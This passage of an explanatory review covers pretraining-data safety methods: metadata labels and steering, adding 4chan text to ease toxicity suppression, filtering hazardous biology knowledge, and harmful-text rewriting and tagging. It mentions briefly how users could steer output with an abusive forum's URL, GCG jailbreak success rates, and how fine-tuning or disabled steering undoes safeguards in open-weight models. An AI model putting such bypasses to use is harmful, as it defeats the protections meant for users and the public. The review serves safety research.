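| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

With the label before the document, models trained with addresses or two-digit quality scores matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, and those trained with free descriptions matched it after 80 billion. With the label after the document, the best models (free descriptions and three-level quality) took 80 billion. These savings are approximate, because two-digit scores and free descriptions both finished at 47.3 when placed first, so the gap between 60 and 80 billion reflects when each model happened to pass the baseline.

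Detailed labels worked better than coarse ones before the document, but when quality scores came after it, coarse scores worked better. The model trained with two-digit scores after the document learned to predict them very accurately. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on this task and neglected others. As evidence, they found that its early layers held less information about a document's topic than the early layers of the model trained with three-level scores.

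Combining addresses with two-digit quality scores helped early in training, but by the end the model was no better than one without metadata. The team also put the same five meaningless tokens in front of documents, which raised the average to 47.1. The model learned to use these tokens differently for high-quality and low-quality text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model somewhere to store an estimate of a document's quality, though a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence.

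### Steering the output

A suitable metadata label before the prompt can also steer a finished model. Gao and colleagues tested this on toxicity, sampling and scoring passages in the same way as Korbak and colleagues. They generated some passages with no prompt and others starting from the address en.wikipedia.org.

The Wikipedia address lowered the average toxicity of both the ordinary model and the MeCo model, but it had a stronger effect on MeCo. The paper describes the reduction as "several-fold" compared with the ordinary model without an address. The MeCo model therefore still responded to addresses after training on 16 billion tokens of plain text.

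This is a fairly easy test because encyclopedia articles seldom call for insults, so much of the reduction may come from the change of subject and genre. The team did not try hostile prompts, so the result doesn't show that a Wikipedia URL would keep the model polite in an argument. URLs are also harder to filter out of user input than special tokens, so a user who wanted abusive output could enter the URL of an abusive forum.

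An address can affect accuracy too. With no solved examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Its score rose to 60.9 with the address of a children's trivia site and fell to 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses, such as www.factquizmaster.com, raised MeCo's average over the ten benchmarks from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's average barely changed.

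This kind of control depends on the label's meaning. A model trained with random strings as labels learns just as efficiently, but nobody could invent a new string that would suggest a reliable quiz site to it. A designer who wants both efficient learning and control therefore needs readable labels.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used a stronger way of applying a label, called classifier-free guidance. The decoder computes the next-token probabilities twice, with and without the label c, and exaggerates the difference:

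p_guided(next token) ∝ p(next token | prompt) · [ p(next token | prompt, c) / p(next token | prompt) ]^γ

With γ = 0 the label has no effect, and γ = 1 is the same as putting the label in the prompt. If a word has a probability of 10% without the label and 20% with it, then at γ = 1.5 its weight is 0.10 × 2^1.5, or about 0.28, before the decoder rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The models continued 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, and GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The table compares guidance at γ = 1.5 in models pretrained with that type of label and in an ordinary model.

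| Prompts | Label | Model trained with the label | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Web address | 8.70 | 8.12 |
| Health | Topic and format | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| Health | Quality score | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| History | Web address | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 7.15 | 6.04 |
| History | Quality score | 6.45 | 7.04 |

Topic and format labels gave the largest advantage on both subjects, even though they had not sped up training. The advantage mostly disappeared without the exaggeration. When the label was simply in the prompt, the model trained with topic and format labels scored 8.26 against 7.79 on health, but 5.23 against 5.95 on history.

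Strong guidance can also make a model write nonsense. A model given the label "Fashion & Beauty" with γ = 4 wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

These tests measure relevance and quality, so they provide little evidence about safety. They do suggest that a designer should choose labels for control by testing control directly, because choosing by training speed would have ruled out the labels that steered best in this experiment.

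### Why short prompts can become harder

Training with metadata can also make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial languages for which they knew which hidden properties had produced each string.

Each string started as a single symbol. In five steps, a program replaced every symbol with two or three new ones according to a set of rules. There were two possible rule sets at each step, which made 2⁵ = 32 grammars. The metadata were five labels recording which rule set the program used at each step.

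The team trained small models with none, one, three or all five of the labels. The models saw the labels on half of the training strings. At test time, they had to complete a string from its first few symbols, without any labels. The table shows how often the completed string was grammatical.

| Labels shown in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
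| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

When prompts were five symbols long, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Their performance recovered on longer prompts, where the models trained with one or three labels did somewhat better than the model trained with none.

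Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden labels from the models' internal activations. On the shortest prompts, the classifiers did no better than chance for the models trained with three or five labels.

Their explanation uses the same kind of average as the source-mixture formula in the first section, with the hidden labels in place of the source. Showing the labels in training makes it easier for the model to learn how strings continue, because it can learn each grammar separately. But it also gives the model less practice at inferring the labels from the prompt.

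Suppose half of a recipe collection comes from a British site that always gives oven temperatures in Celsius, and half from an American site that always uses Fahrenheit. Certain words, such as "courgette", are four times as common on the British site. After one such word, the odds are 4 to 1 that the recipe is British, so a well-trained model should give Celsius a probability of 80%.

Suppose another model trains with the site's name at the top of half the recipes. In those recipes, the model can predict the unit from the name alone, so it gains nothing from noticing the vocabulary. It might then give each clue only a quarter of the proper weight. One clue would shift the odds to 4^0.25, or about 1.4 to 1, and the model would give Celsius a probability of 59%.

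With ten separate clues, the odds are 4^2.5, or 32 to 1, so the probability of Celsius is 97%. The same weakness hardly matters on a long prompt, and not at all if the user names the site.

One of the team's results doesn't fit this explanation well. Models that were worse at inferring the labels should also have been worse at predicting the next symbol early in a string, but at position 5 the loss was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with all five. One wrong symbol makes a whole string ungrammatical, so the completion test may detect errors that are too small to affect the average loss. It is still surprising that such small errors could reduce accuracy from 81% to zero.

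The general pattern does agree with the results on real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a benefit from addresses only when the prompt included solved examples, and Gao and colleagues used five solved examples in their main comparisons. This matters for an assistant because many users type a single short question without any. A fixed system prompt might help if post-training teaches the model what to expect after it, but neither team tested this.

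Higuchi and colleagues recommend against using more metadata than the model could infer from a typical prompt. They mixed labelled and unlabelled strings throughout training, so their experiment doesn't show whether a final phase of only unlabelled text, like MeCo's, would be enough for the model to recover.

### Metadata in a production model

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes metadata conditioning in a much larger model. The model has 196 billion parameters, uses 11 billion of them for each token, and trained on about 17.6 trillion tokens before midtraining. Each training example began with a readable string that gave its content type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject area and source.

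For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both the metadata M and the document x. The loss covered the whole sequence:

−log p(M) − log p(x | M)

StepFun then dropped the first term, so the metadata stayed in front of the document but the model no longer had to predict it. StepFun reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the metadata by this point, so all further training could go towards predicting documents. MeCo leaves out the metadata loss from the beginning because Gao and colleagues found in early tests that including it slightly lowered benchmark scores.

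This change differs from MeCo's plain phase, which removes the address from the text to prepare the model to work without one. StepFun removed only the prediction task, so the model still saw metadata in every example. StepFun's description doesn't include a plain phase.

After midtraining, the model went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and became a capable assistant, scoring 86.4% on LiveCodeBench-v6, a programming test. Metadata strings are therefore compatible with a modern post-training pipeline. StepFun did not report a comparison with a model trained without the strings, so their contribution is unknown. It also did not report using them to control the finished assistant.

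### Fine-tuning a model trained with metadata

Gao and colleagues did not study how metadata conditioning interacts with post-training, which they list as a limitation. Both papers from Fan's group also leave the question to future work. The savings of 33% and 40% therefore apply to base models, and post-training might preserve, enlarge or remove the advantage.

The closest test so far is by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*. They wanted models to give the right answer for the user's country when asked questions like "Which agency releases census numbers?" They trained models of 500 million to 3 billion parameters on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with the web address, country and continent in front of each article.

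The main test used 1,700 questions, each with different right answers for two countries. A model passed if changing the country in the prompt moved its preference towards the right answer for both countries. The prompt named the country for every model in the table.

| Parameters | Pretrained without metadata | Pretrained with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

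Pretraining with metadata helped a little, but model size made a far larger difference. Most of the models' ability to switch answers by country came from including the country in the prompt, which any developer can do without changing the corpus. Metadata also couldn't make up for missing text. Models trained without text from one continent predicted news from that continent less well, whatever labels they had.

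The MAPLE models had no plain phase, which made them worse at predicting articles without metadata. One comparison used a pair of 1-billion-parameter models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On articles with metadata, the model trained with metadata scored 9.33 and the model trained without it scored 9.85. On articles without metadata, they scored 10.45 and 9.97, respectively.

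Mukherjee and colleagues then fine-tuned their 1- and 3-billion-parameter models on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model frozen. For the models pretrained with metadata, they gave every fine-tuning example a header in the same format, with an invented web address and a matching country and continent. The header was unrelated to the correct answer, so this training could have taught the models to ignore it.

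After fine-tuning, the models with metadata were still better at answering questions for the right country and at switching answers between countries. But these models had metadata in both pretraining and the prompt, while the models they were compared with had it in neither. Without metadata, the prompt was identical for both countries, so the comparison models couldn't switch their answers and were bound to lose the switching test. The result shows that the response to metadata survived light fine-tuning, but not how much of that response came from pretraining.

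The experiment also leaves out much of what developers do in post-training. It froze the original weights, which probably makes it easier to preserve what the model learned in pretraining, and it did not include preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. The evaluation covered facts about countries, so the results do not show whether a source label could still reduce harmful output from a finished assistant.

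MeCo offers some indirect evidence on how long a label's effect might last. Its models still responded to addresses after 16 billion tokens of training without them, about a third of Olmo 3's post-training budget. However, those tokens were ordinary web pages, which did not train the models to treat different sources alike. Post-training usually teaches one style of response for every conversation, which might weaken the effect much faster.

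For a designer who wants only the efficiency gain, a final pretraining phase without source labels is the natural choice, because ordinary post-training data don't have them. A designer who wants to steer the assistant with labels should probably keep them in the fine-tuning data, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. Like good and bad tags, the labels should vary with the text, for instance "encyclopedia" before encyclopedic answers and "forum" before conversational ones.

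Either designer should compare the candidates after all of post-training is complete. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the last stretch of pretraining data. The resulting models were within about one point of each other after supervised fine-tuning, but their results differed greatly after the same preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. MeCo changes the format of the text in that last stretch, so testing only after supervised fine-tuning could miss its effect.

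## Keeping toxic text in the corpus so that it is easier to suppress later

A designer can also leave toxic text in the corpus without tags or addresses to identify it, or even add more of it, and rely on post-training to suppress toxic behaviour. The argument is that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity should be easier to steer away from it.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus, after removing documents above various toxicity thresholds. Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The strictest filter kept 61% of the corpus and lowered scores on unrelated question answering by 2.7% on average. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents,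 raised those scores by 1.7% and gave the best recognition of toxicity on every dataset.

The team acknowledges that some of the loss may come from having less text. But a quality classifier also rated the more toxic documents higher on average, probably because books combine well-edited prose with strong language.

Longpre and colleagues did not study models that had gone through alignment training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether pretraining on toxic text makes alignment training work better.

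### Superposition and entanglement

Li and colleagues build on earlier evidence that alignment training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. They reason that if the mechanism will remain anyway, the model might as well represent toxicity clearly enough for a later method to find it.

Networks seem to represent many features, such as "this text is toxic", as directions in the space of their activations. A model usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. This overlap, called superposition, makes steering less precise. If the directions for toxicity and medical language had a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units along the first would also move them 8 units along the second.

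The team defines the entanglement of feature i as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|, where each v is a vector of length 1

Entanglement uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones do. For example, if three features in a plane are spread evenly, with 60° between neighbouring lines, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 30° apart and the third is as far as possible from both, their entanglement rises to 0.87 and the third's falls to 0.26.

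By the Welch bound, at least one of N features in M dimensions must have an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

Li and colleagues tested the effect of data on a tiny transformer with four-dimensional activations. The training data came from three artificial processes, each able to produce four different sequences, which gave 12 features and a bound of 0.43. They varied how much data one process contributed and trained ten models on each mixture.

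When that process contributed little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8, which was still far above the theoretical minimum. The experiment therefore gives more reason to add examples of a rare feature than of one that is already common.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) provides related evidence from full-sized models. For each of several factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, the paper tests whether a simple linear formula can replace the model's own computation. Its main score, causality, is the share of cases in which editing the model's representation of the subject changes the answer as intended, for example from the trumpet to the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument.

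The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training text. Scores were consistently above 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how early in training a relation reached this number.

A model can also recall facts correctly that are hard to edit in this way. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits to that relation worked only 44% of the time. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its pretraining data.

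These results make the hypothesis about toxicity more plausible, but Merullo and colleagues measured a correlation and studied only facts. Toxicity has no subject and object to count, so a designer can't use their thresholds to decide how many toxic documents to include.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an open design with about one billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a filtered dataset, and the toxic text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The team kept the amount of clean text fixed and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%, so the total training text grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

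The added posts did little harm to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at the 20% level, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. The team used the same total number of training tokens for each model in this comparison. All these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so moderate damage could easily go undetected.

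To test whether the model trained on toxic text represented toxicity more clearly, the researchers trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the activations of each attention head. An attention head is a small component that moves information between tokens, and each model has 384 of them. The probes were trained to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones in ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Their average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 points).

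The one-point improvement is small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy. This matters because the steering method changes only the heads where that accuracy is highest. Li and colleagues describe the result as less entanglement, but probe accuracy is a different quantity, since a probe can detect toxicity accurately along a direction that also affects other features.

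### Toxicity after each post-training method

The steering method, inference-time intervention, finds a toxicity direction in each of 30 selected attention heads and shifts their activations away from it as the model generates text. The team tested this steering at three strengths. They also tested a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output, SFT on general instruction data, and DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

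They sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The loss, measured on ordinary web text, shows how much each method damaged the model's language ability. In the table, 0% and 10% are the levels of 4chan text in the pretraining data, and lower is better for both toxicity and loss.

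| Method | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
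| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, adding the 4chan text made the model more toxic, but with every intervention, the model trained on that text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Weak steering also led to less toxic output than MEDA and INST, the labelling methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues, on both prompt sets, and had a lower loss.

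The gain depends heavily on the method. On ToxiGen, adding 4chan text lowered the toxicity score by 20 points with weak steering and 11 with DPO, but by only 3 with a prompt and less than 2 with SFT. SFT reduced the 10% model's toxicity by 12 points, but about 8 of those points only offset the toxicity that the 4chan text had added. A developer who plans to use SFT alone has little reason to add toxic text.

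One possible explanation is that steering and DPO both rely on a contrast between wanted and unwanted text, so they benefit when the model represents that contrast clearly. SFT only teaches the model to imitate good answers. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their SFT data also did not specifically target toxicity, so SFT on polite replies to hostile prompts might do better.

Strong steering also increased loss more in the model trained with 4chan text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the probability it gave the correct next token fell to a little over half its previous value on average (the geometric mean). The clean model's loss rose only to 2.88. Comparing the two models at the same steering strength therefore overstates the benefit of including that text.

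Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 10% model still did much better, scoring 8.19 with medium steering at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.82 with strong steering at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage disappeared at those settings, with the 10% model scoring 14.28 and the clean model 13.33. With weak steering, the 10% model scored 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, slightly better than the clean model's 20.41 at 2.72. The large benefit may be partly specific to ToxiGen, whose statements about ethnic and sexual minorities resemble much of what people post on that 4chan board. The team also trained its probes on ToxiGen.

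Adding toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at the 10% level and then rose, although it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% (26.88) and rose to 29.34 at 20%. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best amount by experiment, since it probably depends on the size of the model and the corpus.

They also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The attack used 200 requests, so the gap between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

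### Does a better representation explain the result?

The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, roughly 2 billion extra tokens at the 10% level. Li and colleagues checked that this did not explain the MMLU scores but did not report a matched comparison for toxicity. Extra training alone seems unlikely to lower a steered toxicity score by 20 points. A more useful control would have added the same amount of polite forum conversation, because 4chan differs from C4 in format, vocabulary and subject as well as in toxicity.

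The proposed explanation also does not easily account for the rebound. Models kept getting better at recognising toxicity as the team raised the share of 4chan text to 25%, but they were easiest to steer away from toxic output at about 10% to 15%. Perhaps the tendency to write toxic text eventually grows faster than steering can offset. A designer should measure behaviour after post-training, because choosing the mix by probe accuracy would have led to too much toxic text.

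These models also trained on only about 20 billion tokens, compared with almost 6 trillion for Olmo 3 7B. Even after some filtering, a large web corpus may already contain enough toxic text for a model to form a clear representation of toxicity, and adding more would then bring only the drawbacks. The experiment tested only toxicity, which an automatic classifier can score sentence by sentence, and deceit or manipulation may behave differently.

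The team did not test whether the improvement survives further fine-tuning. This matters most for models with public weights. Steering happens while the model is running, so anyone with the weights can switch it off, leaving a model that scores 49.50 on ToxiGen instead of 41.40.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

The case for removal is strongest when the unwanted material is technical knowledge and other people will be able to fine-tune the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text on biology topics that someone could misuse. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised data.

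The first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The strong version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the web documents and 9% of the specialised ones. In a more selective version, a classifier screened the flagged documents in the specialised data and removed about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

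The team measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of related but harmless facts. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

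| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Strong, then selective for the specialised data | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. By the team's estimate, this was more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects.

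Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact that a search tool or a user supplies. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The ability to use supplied facts can be useful when a model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer could give trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

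The team also tried adding false documents about the subject to the last stage of training. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the model's test scores, perhaps because the documents taught it enough vocabulary to guess better.

### How durable is filtering?

Two follow-ups from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to compare removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside documents. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, while after document filtering the fraction was about 1/30.

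In the second follow-up, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the removed text as a negative example. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. This is similar to the unlikelihood training that Korbak and colleagues tried on toxic sentences.

They then counted how many tokens of medical articles it took to lower each model's loss on such articles to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the results at about one billion parameters. RMU is an unlearning method, which they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

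| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Change in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

Retraining took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Still, it took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the pretraining total. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject that the researchers wanted to keep.

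The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues report, but the two experiments used different subjects and measured different things. Loss on medical articles can fall quickly as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a specific question requires knowing the fact. Filtering may therefore be better at preventing a model from relearning particular facts than from regaining general fluency in the subject.

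The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. It also advises against relying on filtering alone, partly because researchers still don't know which training text leads to which capabilities.

### Unwanted behaviour and unwanted knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues discuss why their results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues. They suggest that keeping bad text can help with propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not with precise knowledge.

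Removing text from the corpus can prevent a model from acquiring knowledge much more completely than it can prevent behaviour. A model can write an insult with words it learned from novels and news reports, so removing abusive forums doesn't remove the ability. An obscure technical fact, however, may appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them will often be unable to work it out.

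The developer's goals also differ between toxic text and hazardous knowledge. A model that should avoid insults has to recognise them, including indirect ones, and discuss them when a moderator asks for help. For hazardous knowledge, it is often acceptable for the model to be unable to answer.

Some direct evidence supports the first half of this view. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project whose developers had filtered out harmful text in general (discussed further in the next section). The filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing many examples of harmful answers could still make them produce such answers.

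Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with hidden medical tokens refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. This suggests that a model does not always have to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. If it did, filtering should have made refusal harder to learn.

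Their explanation is that the filtered model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic and harmless sentences share many words. Relying on unfamiliar words also makes it hard for the filtered model to make distinctions within the removed subject. Probes on its activations were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train the model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

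The method of removal also matters. The model trained with document filtering learned the refusal task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. A filter can also be too narrow or too broad, as the experiment with invented drugs in the first section showed.

The distinction remains a hypothesis because neither team varied both kinds of text in the same models. Some text also fits neither category well. Stories about AI systems that deceive people, for example, contain both ideas a model might act on and examples of behaviour it should avoid. A later section covers what happens when developers filter out these stories.

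A designer should therefore score documents separately for hazardous knowledge and toxicity. A single "harmful" score would not distinguish a rude argument from a dangerous technical manual. With separate scores, the designer could remove the manual and keep some of the arguments, provided that the planned post-training includes a method that benefits from them and the developer will control how people run the model.

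### Filtering in a current open-weight model

Published practice is less specific than this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight, 501-billion-parameter model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The developers removed duplicate text, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information, but left filters for individual harms to future training runs.

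Beam's refusals come mainly from post-training. Reflection used SFT and RL to train one version of the model for safety and alignment, then trained the final model to imitate both that version and another specialised in capabilities. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

Reflection reports that Beam does not materially increase biological or chemical risks compared with similar open models, so the company may have seen less need to filter out hazardous knowledge. But Beam's weights are public, and O'Brien and colleagues found post-training safeguards easiest to undo in open-weight models. Any filtering would have to happen before pretraining, since the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

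## Rewriting and tagging harmful text, and when in pretraining to start

A designer can rewrite a harmful page to keep the facts and explain what is wrong with the behaviour, instead of deleting the page or leaving it unchanged. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined this rewriting with a tag that marks harmful text. Its SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the models that Korbak and colleagues used for conditional training. They trained on 600 billion tokens, mainly from educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. The team tested them before post-training, after safety tuning and after a further round of fine-tuning on harmless data.

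### Scoring the pages

Maini and colleagues first gave web pages a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Mild profanity scores 1, casual medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and stereotypes about a social group score 3. Slurs and encouragement of self-harm score 4. Hate speech, violent threats and instructions for illegal acts score 5. Because the scale is strict, much of the text that scores 1 or 2 would be acceptable in a newspaper.

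Each page got two scores, one from a 7-billion-parameter language model that followed the written rubric and one from a much smaller classifier trained on examples that a GPT-4 model had scored. The team used the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless pages.

Some of the scorers they tried and rejected made odd mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. Such mistakes do less damage when flagged pages are rewritten rather than removed, because most of a wrongly flagged page survives.

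### Turning harmful pages into new text

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each page that scored 1 to 3 as material for schoolchildren, in a format picked at random, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Its instructions were to keep every main idea, explain why a sensitive idea was sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read on its own. For example, an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the history behind it.

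An early version of the instructions asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, and the model left out too much of the original. Asking instead for a script that a teacher could read aloud preserved more. The final dataset has over 100 billion tokens, about a sixth of the training budget.

The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "teacher" and "student", so that refusals appeared in more varied settings.

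The team then had the model turn these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites, and called the articles moral education data. A dialogue in which someone refuses to help with a scam might become an article on why deceiving people for money is wrong.

Rewriting and tagging deliberately preserve the knowledge in a text, so they are unsuitable for the hazardous technical material discussed in the previous section. A manual rewritten to include warnings may still teach the dangerous steps.

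### A tag scattered through harmful text

The tag is a special token that stands for "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. The number of tags was 5% of the number of tokens in the passage. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* gives a maximum training sequence of 2,048 tokens, so a harmful passage of that length would contain about 100 tags. The team also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

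Korbak and colleagues put their tags before each sentence, where they tell the model what kind of text to write next. The SafeLM tag appears in the middle of harmful text, so the model has to predict it from the words so far. Its probability therefore works as an estimate of harm. If each position in harmful text has a 5% chance of holding a tag, then near the start of a text

p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(harmful | text so far)

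A model that considers the text 60% likely to be harmful should give the tag a probability of 3%.

A model that had learned the tagging pattern perfectly would take a long untagged passage to be safe, because a harmful passage of 100 tokens would have no tags only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). This makes it hard to set a fixed tag probability as the threshold for an alarm. Comparing candidate texts of the same length still works, because the missing tags lower the tag probability for all of them.

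### Safe Beam Search

Ordinary beam search builds several candidate texts, or beams, in parallel. At each step it extends every beam with likely next tokens and keeps the k most probable results. Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, adds a check for the tag:

1. Extend each of the k beams with its N most probable next tokens.
2. For each of the kN candidates, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
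3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the k most probable texts.

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "The neighbour's dog barks all night, so I", with k = 2 and N = 3. The two current beams add "will" (probability 0.30) and "might" (0.20). The table shows invented probabilities for their six extensions.

| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag next | Outcome |
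|---|---|---|---|
| will poison | 0.12 | 0.035 | Discarded for its tag probability |
| will talk | 0.09 | 0.002 | Kept |
| will ask | 0.03 | 0.001 | Dropped as less probable |
| might call | 0.07 | 0.004 | Discarded for its tag probability |
| might hurt | 0.05 | 0.030 | Discarded for its tag probability |
| might move | 0.04 | 0.003 | Kept |

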